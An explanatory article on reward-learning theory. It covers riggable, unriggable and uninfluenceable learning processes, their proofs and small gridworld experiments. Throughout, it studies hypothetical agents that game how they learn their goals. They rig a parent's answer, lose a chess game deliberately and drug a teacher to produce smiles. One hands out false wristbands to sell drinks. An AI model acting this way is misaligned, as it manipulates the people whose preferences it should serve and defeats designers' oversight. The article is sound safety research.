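| Child asks its father | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Robot cooks, sets "cook", stops | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |
| Robot cooks, stops | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

In both cases, the agent's preferred policy has lower scores in the two middle columns but a higher value in the last one. The agent accepts the penalty and the walk in order to move the final weight onto the easier function.

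### When a learner will make this sacrifice

Armstrong and colleagues prove two results about such sacrifices:

1. If a learning process is unriggable, a policy that maximises its value never sacrifices reward with certainty to any other policy.
2. A learning process is riggable if and only if there is some affine relabelling of its reward functions under which the value-maximising policy does sacrifice reward with certainty.

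The first result has a short proof under the stricter condition from 2018. Suppose that the best policy, π*, sacrifices reward to another policy, π. By the definition of sacrifice, for each candidate R there is a number g(R) below the worst score R could give under π and above the best score it could give under π*. Let w(R) be the expected final probability of R, which is the same for both policies because the process is unriggable. Under π, every candidate R gives a score above g(R), so the value of π is more than Σ w(R) × g(R). By the same argument, the value of π* is less than that sum. So π is better than π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* is best.

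This argument doesn't apply to the child in world BD because its two policies have different weights. Asking the mother puts all the weight on R_B, where g lies between 9 and 10, while asking the father puts it all on R_D, where g lies between 0 and 1.

The 2020 paper uses the weaker condition, which fixes only the average reward function, and there the first result needs a qualification. The published proof extends g from single candidates to mixtures of them. This works only if a mixture gets the same g however one makes it up, and that can fail with four candidates. Suppose an action a leads to outcome h₁ or h₂, and an action b leads to k₁ or k₂, with equal chances in each case. The agent learns a different reward function after each outcome:

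| Reward function | Learned after | Score for h₁ | Score for h₂ | Score for k₁ | Score for k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | h₁ | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| R₂ | h₂ | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R₃ | k₁ | 5 | 5 | 4 | −4 |
| R₄ | k₂ | 5 | 5 | −4 | 4 |

The average of R₁ and R₂ and the average of R₃ and R₄ both give scores of 5, 5, 0 and 0, so the process is unriggable by the 2020 definition. But the agent values a at 1 and b at 4, so it chooses b, although a scores higher under all four functions. The first result always holds under the stricter condition. It holds under the weaker one when only one set of weights can produce the average function, as with two different candidates.

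The second result depends on relabelling. A relabelling replaces each candidate with another reward function and leaves the learning rule alone, so any history that led to R now leads to R's replacement. It is affine if it preserves weighted averages. For example, an even mixture of two candidates becomes an even mixture of their replacements.

The proof that a riggable process always has such a relabelling starts at the latest point where the agent can still rig the process. Two actions available there, a and a′, lead to different expected reward functions, A and B, and nothing the agent does afterwards changes the expected result. The proof replaces every candidate with a function that depends only on this choice. Each replacement gives some number x if the agent takes a, x + 1 if it takes a′, and 0 if it does anything else, with x set to 1 for the replacement of A and −1 for the replacement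 of B.

An agent that takes a expects to be scored by the replacement for A, which gives 1. An agent that takes a′ expects to be scored by the replacement for B, which gives −1 + 1 = 0. Everything else also gives 0, so the best choice is a, even though a′ scores one point more than a under every replacement. In world BD, the replacement for R_B would give 1 for asking the mother and 2 for asking the father, and the replacement for R_D would give −1 and 0 respectively. The child would ask its mother and score one point less under both functions than if it had asked its father.

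Conversely, relabelling preserves averages, so an unriggable process stays unriggable under any relabelling. The first result then rules out sacrifice, subject to the same qualification.

Because the theorem allows the reward functions to be relabelled, it does not show that a riggable agent will sacrifice anything with the functions it actually has. In world BD without the penalty, for example, the child rigs its career but loses nothing under either function, since each gives the same score whichever parent the child asks. The replacement functions in the proof are also artificial. They reward one choice at one moment, and several quite different candidates may end up with the same replacement. The theorem does establish that no riggable rule is safe by virtue of its structure. If such an agent avoids throwing reward away, this is because of the particular scores involved, which a designer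 who has left the reward function to be learned may not know in advance.

### Reduction to one ordinary reward function

An unriggable learner behaves like an agent that had a single, ordinary reward function from the start. That function scores each step by the estimate the agent holds at that step:

R*(hᵢ) = Σ P(R | hᵢ, ρ) × R(hᵢ)

This is the same scoring rule that made the robot go back and forth between its levers. When the agent can't push its estimate in either direction, the rule is harmless and agrees with the full value function.

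*Reward function learning* proves this by considering one candidate R and one step i at a time. Suppose the agent has reached history h and step i is still to come. In the full value function, this step contributes the expected value of P(R | hₙ, ρ) × R(hᵢ), the final probability of R times the reward R gives at step i. Once the agent reaches step i, R(hᵢ) is fixed and only the final probability of R is uncertain. Because the process is unriggable, the expected final probability equals the probability at step i, P(R | hᵢ, ρ). The step therefore contributes the expected value of P(R | hᵢ, ρ) × R(hᵢ), which is also what R* contributes for this candidate and step. Summing over all candidates and future steps gives the same total for the full value function and for R*.

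For past steps, R(hᵢ) is fixed, and the expected final probability of R equals its present probability, whatever the agent does next. The contribution from these steps may differ from what R* recorded at the time, but future actions can't change either amount, so neither affects which action is best.

The two calculations agree on averages, though they may disagree about any single episode. In the house where the owner stands in place of the "cook" lever, a robot that cooks, walks to the owner and stops gets 0.8 or −0.2, depending on the owner's answer, for an average of 0.3. Under R*, the robot gets half credit for the pizzas when it cooks them, so its total is always 0.3. In the house with levers, R* also gives this route 0.3, but the full value function gives it 0.8. The 0.5 difference comes entirely from the robot moving its own estimate from one half to 1.

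This is why an unriggable learner can use Q-learning, the step-by-step method that fails in the house with levers. When the robot cooks before it has seen its owner, it can record half credit immediately. The owner's answer will later raise or lower that credit, but the expected change is zero. The robot has to treat its current estimate as part of its situation, along with its position, because the same action can earn different amounts at different estimates. A riggable learner has to wait until the end of the episode to assign credit, which *Reward function learning* calls a Monte Carlo method.

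The reduction also makes the agent indifferent to past reward. If no action can change the expected weight on cooking, the robot can't later raise the expected worth of pizzas it has already cooked. It would visit its owner only if the owner's answer could help it choose what to do next.

But an agent with one ordinary reward function can still do a lot of harm by pursuing it. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* describes a process that assigns probability 1, on every history, to a reward function that measures how much the agent's human teacher smiles. No policy can change that probability, so the process is unriggable. The agent still has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling, because unriggability removes only the gain from changing which reward function the agent ends up with, not the gain from maximizing that function in harmful ways.

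Unriggability also makes it harder for designers to correct a system as it runs. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify at run time will almost certainly be riggable, so making one unriggable requires settling much of the learning rule rigorously in advance. Most methods that use human feedback are riggable. *Reward function learning* suggests that designers might still use them, accepting a small amount of rigging in return for other good qualities, and that researchers should work out how to measure and limit the rigging. The 2020 paper leaves open whether there are "almost unriggable" processes that would be easier to specify and modify.

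## Learning processes that track facts the agent cannot change

The child that considers all four worlds equally likely has an unriggable learning process, but only because the effects of its choice in BD and DB cancel. Armstrong and colleagues define a stricter property that rules out such an effect in each world. They call a learning process **uninfluenceable** if it gathers evidence only about facts that the agent's actions cannot change. In the drug comparison that Ryan Carey suggested to Armstrong, an uninfluenceable process corresponds to a drug that has no effect on any individual patient.

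### The definition

The definition starts from a rule, η, that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment. In the simplest case, η assigns one reward function to each environment, such as the cooking function to a house whose owner wants cooking. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses the history to update its prior over environments. Its probability for a reward function is then

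P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

with the sum running over all environments μ. A learning process ρ is uninfluenceable, for a given prior, if some η makes this equation true for every reward function and every complete history. The history appears only in the last factor, where it serves as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. From any history h, and for any policy π,

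Σ P(hₙ | h, π, ξ) × P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The left side is the expected final probability of R. The right side follows from conservation of expected evidence, since the probability the agent expects to assign to each environment in the future equals the one it assigns now, whatever it does. The policy π does not appear on the right, so the agent can't affect this expectation.

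This line establishes the stricter condition from 2018, so an agent with an uninfluenceable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty, no matter how many candidate reward functions it has.

Rohin Shah illustrates the difference between such a process and a cruder one with an example in a 2020 issue of the Alignment Newsletter. A robot is trying to learn whether Alice prefers apples or bananas, and uses the rule "if Alice eats an apple, infer that she likes apples". Apples are easier for the robot to grasp, so it throws away the bananas. Alice eats an apple because there is nothing else, and the robot infers that she likes apples.

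An uninfluenceable process would not reach this conclusion. Let η assign the apple function to the environment where Alice prefers apples and the banana function to the other, and let the robot start with probability one half on each. Alice's choice is informative if she has both fruits in front of her, but if she has only apples, she eats one in either environment, so Bayes' rule leaves the probabilities at one half. The process discounts evidence that the robot staged, as long as the robot knows how its actions affect what Alice does.

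Everitt and Hutter have a similar concept in a different notation, and Armstrong finds that the two formalisms match closely. Everitt and Hutter split each observation into a state, which the reward function scores, and data, from which the agent learns about the user's reward function. To the agent, the user's reward function is another unknown part of the environment, and an agent that learns it by direct Bayesian updating has an uninfluenceable learning process.

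### The parents example, twice

Suppose that the child's parents always agree, so that BB and DD each have probability one half. Let η assign R_B to BB and R_D to DD. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", it rules out DD. BB then has probability 1, so R_B does too, which matches the child's learning process. The other three histories work the same way. The process is uninfluenceable because the right career is a settled fact about the child's world, and either parent can reveal it.

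Now suppose that all four worlds are equally likely, which makes the process unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove by contradiction that no η can produce it:

1. If the child asks its mother and hears "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and R_B must have probability 1. The formula therefore requires ½P(R_B | BB, η) + ½P(R_B | BD, η) = 1. Neither probability can exceed 1, so both equal 1, and BD must have R_B as its reward function.
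2. If the child asks its father and hears "doctor", BD and DD are equally likely, and R_D must have probability 1. By the same reasoning, BD must have R_D as its reward function.

World BD cannot have both. The argument works whenever BD has nonzero probability, even if the worlds aren't equally likely, because a weighted average of numbers no greater than 1 can equal 1 only if every number with nonzero weight is 1. A symmetric argument works for DB.

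The child's process falls into one of three classes, depending on the prior. It is uninfluenceable if BD and DB both have probability zero, unriggable but influenceable if they have the same positive probability, and riggable if their probabilities differ.

The middle case requires an exact balance, and *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* points out that a little extra information usually upsets it. Suppose the child still considers all four worlds equally likely, then finds its mother's diary and learns what she would say. If she would say "banker", the child asks her and scores 10. If she would say "doctor", it asks its father instead, who is equally likely to give either answer, and its expected score is 5.5. Finding the diary raises the child's average score from 5.5 to 7.75, and its average probability of becoming a banker from 1/2 to 3/4. The child would therefore accept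 a penalty of up to 2.25 to read the diary, and would use the diary only to decide whom to ask.

If the parents always agree, the child can learn from the diary which career is right but can't use that knowledge to get a different answer, and the average stays at 5.5. A process that stays unriggable given any further true information is uninfluenceable.

### What an unriggable learner can still do

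An agent may gain from being certain of its goal even if it has learned nothing true. The household robot expects a reward of 0.6 when it thinks its job is equally likely to be cooking or washing, and an average of 0.7 if someone tells it at once which job it has. It would also average 0.7 if it could toss a coin and adopt whichever job came up. The toss doesn't rig the learning process, because each job still has probability one half, but the robot would then specialise in a job that nobody chose.

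*Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes an agent that can either wait for a person to confirm its reward function or randomise the function itself. Either way, it ends up with each of the two candidate functions half the time. If the learning process accepts both routes, the agent has a reason to randomise whenever the person is slow. If the process accepts only the person's answer, it is uninfluenceable, and the agent has to wait for that answer to learn anything.

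*Reward function learning* makes a similar point with a house that contains an adult and an infant. The adult knows which job needs doing, and the infant answers at random. The robot's learning process adopts whichever answer the robot hears first. This process is unriggable because, as far as the robot knows, each person is equally likely to say "cook" or "wash".

The robot has no reason to prefer asking the adult over asking the infant. Suppose the infant is one square to the west, where the "wash" lever stood, and the adult is two squares to the east, where the "cook" lever stood. Asking the infant and doing the job it names takes three active turns and is worth 0.6 to the robot, the same as doing both jobs without asking. Asking the adult takes five turns and is worth 0.5. But the infant names the wrong job half the time, so asking the infant is worth only 0.225 when judged by the adult's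 wishes.

The trouble is worse if the agent can match reward functions to situations. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides its side. On heads, the agent plays white, and its reward function is R_white, which gives 1 if white wins and 0 otherwise. On tails, it plays black, and its reward function is R_black = 1 − R_white. Before the toss, the agent can either do nothing or take an action that inverts the reward function it will get without changing the side it will play.

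The process is unriggable. If the agent does nothing, it gets R_white when the coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2. If it inverts, it gets R_white when the coin lands tails, which also has probability 1/2. The same is true of R_black.

But inverting lets the agent score 1 by losing. If it inverts and plays white, it earns reward unless white wins, and if it inverts and plays black, it earns reward if white wins. Since losing a chess game on purpose is far easier than winning one, the agent inverts and loses. It doesn't sacrifice reward with certainty, because R_white and R_black are opposites and no policy can do better under both.

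As Shah explains in the Alignment Newsletter, unriggability fixes only the average of the final reward functions over environments, so an agent may still be able to pair each function with an environment where it is easy to satisfy. Shah's example is a student who gets her teacher to set early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. The proportion of early and late deadlines stays the same, but she no longer has a hard project with an early deadline.

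Shah says this would probably also satisfy uninfluenceability, depending on the exact formalisation. It would not if the teacher has already settled the deadline for each project, because the student's manipulation then changes the deadline in particular worlds. But a theorem in the 2020 paper implies that the same manipulation can satisfy uninfluenceability under a different list of worlds.

### Redescribing an unriggable process

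Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable process over a different, usually larger, set of environments. Under both processes, each observation has the same probability after every history and action, and the average reward function is the same after each complete history.

This is possible because an agent lives through only one history. A child that asks its mother never finds out what its father would have said. The probabilities of what the child sees depend on each parent's answers separately, so a designer can choose how the two parents' answers are correlated.

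*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* uses this freedom to introduce a ghost that has already decided whether the child should be a banker or a doctor, and that possesses whichever parent the child asks. There are now two worlds instead of four, and the child hears "banker" with the same probability as before, whichever parent it asks. The ghost's decision is a fact the child can't change, so the process is uninfluenceable. It is also stable, because reading the ghost's diary would shift the child's estimate by the same amount for both parents.

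The general proof uses deterministic worlds, each of which specifies the result of every action the agent might take. The only uncertainty is which world the agent starts in. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, shows that such a list of worlds always exists for a limited number of turns. (A POMDP is a standard model of an environment that the agent sees only in part.)

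The chess coin example uses four worlds, HH, HT, TH and TT, each with a probability of 1/4. In world HT, the coin lands heads if the agent does nothing and tails if it inverts, and the other worlds are named the same way. Each world's reward function is the initial average, ½R_white + ½R_black, plus one correction for each action. The correction is the amount by which that action and its result in that world would change the agent's average reward function.

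In world HT, doing nothing produces heads and therefore R_white, a change of ½R_white − ½R_black. Inverting produces tails and therefore also R_white, which is the same change again. The total is (3/2)R_white − ½R_black. The four worlds come out like this:

| World | Reward function | Score if white wins | Score otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| HT | (3/2)R_white − ½R_black | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| TH | (3/2)R_black − ½R_white | −0.5 | 1.5 |
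| HH | ½R_white + ½R_black | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TT | ½R_white + ½R_black | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that does nothing and sees heads must be in HT or HH, with equal probability. The average of their reward functions is R_white, as in the original process. If the agent inverts and sees heads, it must be in TH or HH, and the average is R_black, which also matches the original process. The correction for the action the agent didn't take drops out, because in an unriggable process the expected change is zero for every action. The moves of the chess game need no corrections, since the agent learns nothing more about its reward function after the toss.

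In the new description, the agent only learns which of four worlds it is in, and it can't change that, so the process is uninfluenceable. But the average reward function after every history is the same as before, which leaves the value of every policy unchanged, so the agent still inverts and loses on purpose. For every badly behaved unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that behaves identically, so uninfluenceability alone cannot guarantee good behaviour.

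The new reward functions look odd, and others are possible. Armstrong and colleagues note that in the parents example one could equally assign 2R_B to BB, 2R_D to DD and zero to the other two worlds. The chess coin has an even simpler alternative, similar to the ghost. It keeps only HT and TH, with probability one half each, and assigns R_white to HT and R_black to TH. The colour that should win is then a fact settled before the agent acts, and the "inverting" action changes the side the agent plays.

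On this description, the agent's behaviour is sensible. If the owner wants white to win and lets the agent choose its side, the easiest way to satisfy them is to play black and lose. The same behaviour is a failure if the owner wanted the agent to play well on whichever side it got. The agent's observations are the same in both cases, so the agent cannot tell from them which description is right.

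Sometimes the redescription needs worlds that couldn't exist. In another variant from Armstrong and colleagues, each parent writes down an answer before the child chooses whom to ask. The child adopts the chosen parent's answer, then sees both answers. It now knows which of the four original worlds it is in, so the construction must add twelve more, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. Each of the sixteen worlds has probability 1/16, and the impossible effects cancel, so the child's predictions are still correct.

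One can block these redescriptions by restricting which environments count as the same. Armstrong calls two environments counterfactually equivalent if even several agents comparing their observations could not tell them apart, where the agents act differently in the same environment and chance events turn out the same way for all of them. Suppose the coin in the chess example lands the same way whether or not the agent inverts. Two agents, one of which inverts, would then always see the same side. In the version with only HT and TH, they would always see opposite sides. The two agents could therefore tell these environments apart by comparing what they saw, although a single agent could not.

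The definition in *Uninfluenceable learning agents* allows only counterfactually equivalent redescriptions. The agent that randomises its own reward function fails this test, even though its learning process would be uninfluenceable in another environment that looks the same to it. The chess agent also fails. For the property to be meaningful, a designer must therefore decide which environments are possible, including what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The designer can't infer this from the agent's behaviour.

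### Choosing the right fact

Even with a realistic list of environments, the definition doesn't require η to be a good rule. *Reward function learning* lists several bad rules that satisfy it. A process that assigns the same probabilities on every history is uninfluenceable because it never learns anything. So is "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite", which only swaps the reward functions. "Ask the infant" is also uninfluenceable, provided that the adult's answer has no effect. The infant's answer is as much a fact about the house as the adult's, and the robot will make an effort to learn it.

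*Learning and manipulating learning* accepts this separation between how an agent learns and what it learns. In its example with two guards, an AI may ask one of them at random whether people prefer cake or death, and take the answer as the truth. If the guard says "cake", the AI has learned that either the guard is truthful and people prefer cake, or the guard is lying and people prefer death. The post counts this as proper learning, though the fact learned is useless. However, the process is uninfluenceable only if the AI does not choose which guard to ask, because one guard lies and the other doesn't, so they always contradict each other, like the parents in BD and DB.

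The post argues that observable facts alone do not establish what people prefer, so a designer must supply the link between the two. This may be easy for a household chore, but it is unclear whether there is a suitable fact to link to for human values in general. In the discussion under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong says that when an AI asks a person about their preferences, the AI learns something, the person learns something about themselves, and the person forms new preferences. Armstrong thinks these effects cannot be cleanly separated, and that no abstract fact about the universe corresponds to "our preferences".

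Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagree about whether a person's values already exist when the agent starts learning. One distinguishes narrow values, such as having a nice time or staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious values about how the universe should go in the long run. This commenter argues that many narrow values exist at the start, but ambitious ones form only after long reflection, so an agent can't infer them from a person's present behaviour. Another replies that a person's values are already implicit in the algorithm their brain runs, and that some of the many possible interpretations of that algorithm are more natural than others. This second commenter also asks why anyone would care now about the outcome of reflection if values appeared only at the end of it.

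The definition of uninfluenceability requires a fact that is already settled or will be settled independently of the agent. If the second commenter is right, η could in principle assign a reward function to each kind of brain, although finding that η would be very hard. But if the first is right, no such η exists for long-term values, because those values depend on a process of reflection that the agent may affect.

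Koen Holtman, commenting on *Learning and manipulating learning*, raises a more basic objection and calls the paper's mathematical route "most likely a dead end". In his example, an agent rewarded for its teacher's smiles has reason to drug the teacher. The smile process is uninfluenceable as well as unriggable, so uninfluenceability, which is supposed to prevent manipulation, does not stop a powerful optimiser from treating the teacher's mind as a means to reward.

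Holtman suggests adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment, as some of Everitt and Hutter's models do. Holtman also considers it more natural to look first for ways to constrain the actual environment, and to constrain the learning process only where that fails. If people's feedback clearly depends on what the agent does, Holtman worries that an uninfluenceable process may rest on strange assumptions about the environment, with unsafe or wasteful results. Holtman tried to construct a toy example of this but found none that made the point clearly. The sixteen worlds of the written answers involve strange assumptions, but these are harmless because their effects cancel.

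The smile example is correct, and it is an instance of the constant process that *Reward function learning* listed in 2018. Replacing the smile function with a better one would remove the incentive to drug the teacher, with no other change to the learning process. Holtman grants that uninfluenceability may be worth having as one property among several, and supports the broader project of defining safety properties mathematically. The objection is therefore strong against treating uninfluenceability as sufficient for safety, but weaker against using it to remove one particular motive.

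Armstrong and colleagues claim only that an uninfluenceable learning process can't be manipulated at all; an agent could still manipulate the people around it. The group also acknowledges that fully defining many uninfluenceable reward functions could require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect a program's symbols to the things they stand for. A designer who wants an agent to learn by "asking a parent" must define both "asking" and "parent" in terms that the agent can't satisfy in some unintended way, such as by asking a recording. The group's method for making any process uninfluenceable uses the reward function that the agent would have learned under a default policy. This avoids the need to find a ready-made fact about people's values, but it still depends on such definitions.

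## Default policies: taking the reward from what would have happened otherwise

A designer can tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. The note already exists, so an agent that properly obeys this instruction has an uninfluenceable learning process. Armstrong and colleagues compare this with an instruction to maximise the reward function that will be in the envelope an hour from now. The learning process is then highly riggable, because the agent can write the note itself.

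Under the third instruction, the agent must maximise the reward function that somebody would have put in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it gains nothing by doing so because it would learn nothing about what would otherwise have been there.

Everitt and Hutter describe an earlier version of the envelope idea, proposed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2014. People write down their values and hide them, and the agent tries to work out what they wrote and act on it. This gives the agent a reason to use any data it can find about human values, but it requires someone to be able to write those values down first. The third instruction doesn't need a finished text, because the process that leads to the note can include questions, answers and second thoughts. Armstrong and colleagues turn this instruction into a general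 method for making any learning process uninfluenceable.

### The construction

The designer starts with a learning process ρ, which may be riggable, and chooses a default policy, π₀. The agent never has to follow π₀. The construction has three steps:

1. Take one possible environment μ and suppose that the agent follows π₀ there for the whole episode. This gives every complete history h′ a probability, P(h′ | π₀, μ).

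2. Work out what ρ would conclude from each of these hypothetical histories, and average the results:

P(R | μ, η) = Σ P(h′ | π₀, μ) × P(R | h′, ρ)

3. Do this for every environment, then average over environments, weighting each by its probability given the actual history hₙ:

P(R | hₙ, ρ₀) = Σ P(R | μ, η) × P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

The resulting learning process, ρ₀, is uninfluenceable because the third step has the form that the definition requires, using the rule η from the second step. The first two steps don't depend on the agent's real actions, so those actions cannot affect η.

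Suppose the child in the parents example considers all four worlds equally likely, and the default policy is to ask the mother. The second step assigns the banking function R_B to worlds BB and BD, and the medicine function R_D to DB and DD. If the child now asks its father and hears "banker", only BB and DB remain possible, so its probability for R_B stays at one half. Under the original process, it would have become certain of R_B.

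The designer has to be careful about how the listed environments represent chance. Suppose the designer lists a single environment, in which the mother decides by tossing a coin. The second step then gives each career a probability of one half, and no observation can change this, because the child has no other environment to consider. Even a child that followed the default policy exactly and heard "banker" would still be undecided. The designer can avoid this by listing two environments, one for each way the coin could land, so that the child can tell from the mother's answer which one it is in.

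### Experiments in a gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the method on a grid of four squares by three. The agent starts with its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. A pile of money, worth 10 under R_B, is immediately north of the agent, and a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D, is immediately south. Every turn reduces the reward by 0.1 under both functions. An episode ends when the agent takes either object or walks into a wall, and lasts at most ten turns.

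The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks, and gives each reward function a probability of one half until then. The counterfactual agent uses the default policy "east, east, east", which leads to the mother and then into the wall, so its correct reward function is whichever one the mother would name.

Both agents learned by Q-learning, with a random action one time in ten. Their situation consisted of one of twelve positions and one of three beliefs (certain of R_B, certain of R_D or evenly split), for 36 combinations in all. Q-learning, which fails in the house with levers, works here because taking the money or the stethoscope ends the episode. Armstrong and colleagues ran it 1,000 times for each of four priors, and took the counterfactual agent's reward function as the correct one for both agents:

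| What the agent knows at the start | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both say "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| All four worlds equally likely | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With the first prior, the counterfactual agent already knows what its mother would say, so it goes straight to the money and gets 10 − 0.1 = 9.9. The standard agent knows this too, but its learning process counts only answers it has heard. It walks to its mother, hears what it expected and comes back for the money, which takes five turns. Going straight north would have scored 0.4 more under either reward function, so the standard agent sacrifices reward with certainty.

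With the second prior, the standard agent avoids asking. Asking either parent would make it certain of R_D, under which it can earn at most 0.9, even without the walk. If it asks nobody, it values the money at 5, half of 10, so it goes north for a nominal reward of 4.9. Under the correct reward function the money is worthless, so the agent actually gets -0.1, the penalty for its turn. The counterfactual agent goes south and gets 0.9.

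With the third prior, the standard agent asks its father because he is nearer. It gets back to the money or the stethoscope by its third turn and scores 9.7 or 0.7, an average of 5.2. But the parents disagree half the time, and the standard agent then fetches the wrong object and scores −0.3, so its true average is (5.2 − 0.3)/2 = 2.45. The counterfactual agent needs five turns to consult its mother and averages 5.0, slightly more than the 4.9 it would get by going straight for the money.

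With the last prior, the counterfactual agent can also ask its father, since his answer reveals what its mother would say, and both agents learn the same policy.

The third result depends on taking the mother's answer as correct. If the father's answer were correct, the standard agent's 5.2 would be its true score, and the agent that consults the mother would average (5.0 − 0.5)/2 = 2.25. The first two results hold whichever parent is correct. The pointless walk loses 0.4 under both reward functions, and when both parents say "doctor", the agent that refuses to ask is wrong by either parent's standard. The experiments are also very small, and the experimenters built in the rules by which each agent's beliefs change, so neither agent had to work out what would have happened under the default policy.

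### The default policy decides the reward

Changing the default policy changes what the agent is trying to do. Suppose again that the agent knows it is in world BD, where its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor":

| Default policy | Reward function it fixes | Agent's best move | Value by that function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | R_B | North, to the money | 9.9 |
| Ask the father | R_D | South, to the stethoscope | 0.9 |
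| Ask nobody | ½R_B + ½R_D | North, to the money | 4.9 |

All three learning processes are uninfluenceable. An agent whose default policy is to ask nobody keeps the even mixture whatever its parents tell it. A default policy that picks a parent at random also gives the even mixture in BD, but gives a definite answer in BB and DD, where the parents agree.

The designer can't choose a default policy by comparing the numbers in the last column, because each comes from a different reward function. An agent that could choose its own default policy would choose to ask the mother, which gives 9.9, and would again be rigging its reward. The designer therefore has to set the default policy in advance, based on whether the answers it would produce are the right ones to follow.

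The simplest default policy is inaction. It suits the envelope example, where people would have written the note without the agent's help, but not a robot that learns by asking questions, because an inactive robot would never ask any. Inaction can also mean more than one thing. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of agents designed to disturb the world as little as possible, distinguishes a world where nobody ever switched the agent on from one where the agent is on but produces only an empty output. In the second case, the owner of a new robot that stands motionless might well call the manufacturer, and what the owner says would become part of what the robot should optimise.

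Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring rules, one of which uses inaction as its default. This rule scores a system's behaviour by the reward functions people would have had if the system had done nothing. It lets people's views develop over time, but rules out the system helping them reach better views than they would have reached alone. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice, and advise more caution about influencing people where defining it is especially hard.

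Another candidate is a pure learner, a policy whose only objective is to find out the reward function. It does no better with one answer than another, so it would not push people towards an easy one. But its objective includes nothing else, so it might treat people badly to get an answer. It is also only as good as its learning process. For example, in the house with the adult and the infant, a pure learner that accepts the first answer it hears would ask whoever was nearer.

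Everitt and Hutter propose using a default policy that designers know to be safe, perhaps one trained in an isolated simulation to below human-level competence. In a version of their grid with rocks and diamonds, an agent can learn what its user wants from an expert, or from a fool who is happy with anything. The safe policy stays in the left half of the map, where the expert is. The agent may explore everywhere and meet the fool, but it optimises the reward function it would have learned if it had stayed on the left. The reward model can treat the feedback as accurate because the designers know which half of the map is safe and chose a default policy that never reaches the fool.

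### A robot that hands out wristbands

In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use a default policy that doesn't steer what the agent learns but would lose too much reward if the agent followed it. A robot works at the door of a concert venue and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the people who arrive are old enough to drink, and judging this by looks gives the right answer two times in three. At the door, the robot can give someone an "18 and over" wristband, refuse them one, or ask for ID, which shows whether they are old enough. If the robot doesn't ask, a human checks the person's ID one time in a hundred and corrects any mistake.

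The robot loses 1 point whenever a human corrects it and 1 whenever it asks for ID. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one.

Either half of this reward works well alone. A robot with only the door reward gives wristbands to the people who look old enough, since its expected penalty is then 1/300 per person, and asking for ID would subtract a full point. A robot with only the bar reward serves the people who have wristbands. But a robot with both rewards gives everyone a wristband so that it can sell more drinks later. This earns 0.99 per person, while giving out wristbands by appearance earns 149/300, or about 0.50.

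Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedy is to reward drinks according to whether the person would have a wristband if the robot always asked for ID. Under that default policy, everyone who is old enough gets a wristband and nobody else does. The robot's estimate of the probability that the person would have a wristband is therefore its estimate of the probability that they are old enough, which it can't change by handing out wristbands.

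The default policy itself would score −1 per person. It loses a point at the door every time, and at the bar, where the model treats asking for ID as serving at random, it gains nothing on average. But the robot only has to predict what the policy would lead to. The change affects the value of its real options as follows:

| Policy | Value if the actual wristband counts | Value if the default policy's wristband counts |
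|---|---|---|
| Wristbands by looks, drinks to wristband holders | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Wristbands for everyone, drinks to all who keep them | 0.99 | 0 |
| ID checks for everyone, drinks to wristband holders | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Under the new reward, serving someone who has probability p of being old enough is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. This is about 1/3 for someone who looks old enough and −1/3 for someone who doesn't. The robot no longer gains by serving everyone, and Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that its best policy is to give wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough.

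About a third of the people the robot serves are still under age, because asking for ID lowers the robot's reward as much as serving one wrong drink. The default policy would have got every wristband right. Using that policy to define the reward removes the robot's incentive to hand out false wristbands, but does not make the robot as careful as the policy.

### Estimating what would have happened

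The wristband robot can easily work out what its default policy would lead to, because it knows that an ID check is always correct. Most agents would have to estimate this from a history in which they followed a different policy. Everitt and Hutter argue that what an agent learns under one policy can improve its predictions about another. For example, an agent that has met both the expert and the fool can predict what each would have told it. They estimate that such predictions take about as much computation as full Bayesian reasoning about the user's reward function, and they cite early work that approximates them with neural networks.

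Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the agent's influence, so better computing doesn't solve the whole problem. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats the default policy as one case of a more general method. A designer marks part of the world as "delicate", such as a user's political views or the code that computes the reward, and the agent gets credit only for effects that do not pass through this part. To calculate that credit, the designer has to fill in how the delicate part would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments cannot determine such effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. A simulation can supply these assumptions, because its designer can rerun it under a different policy.

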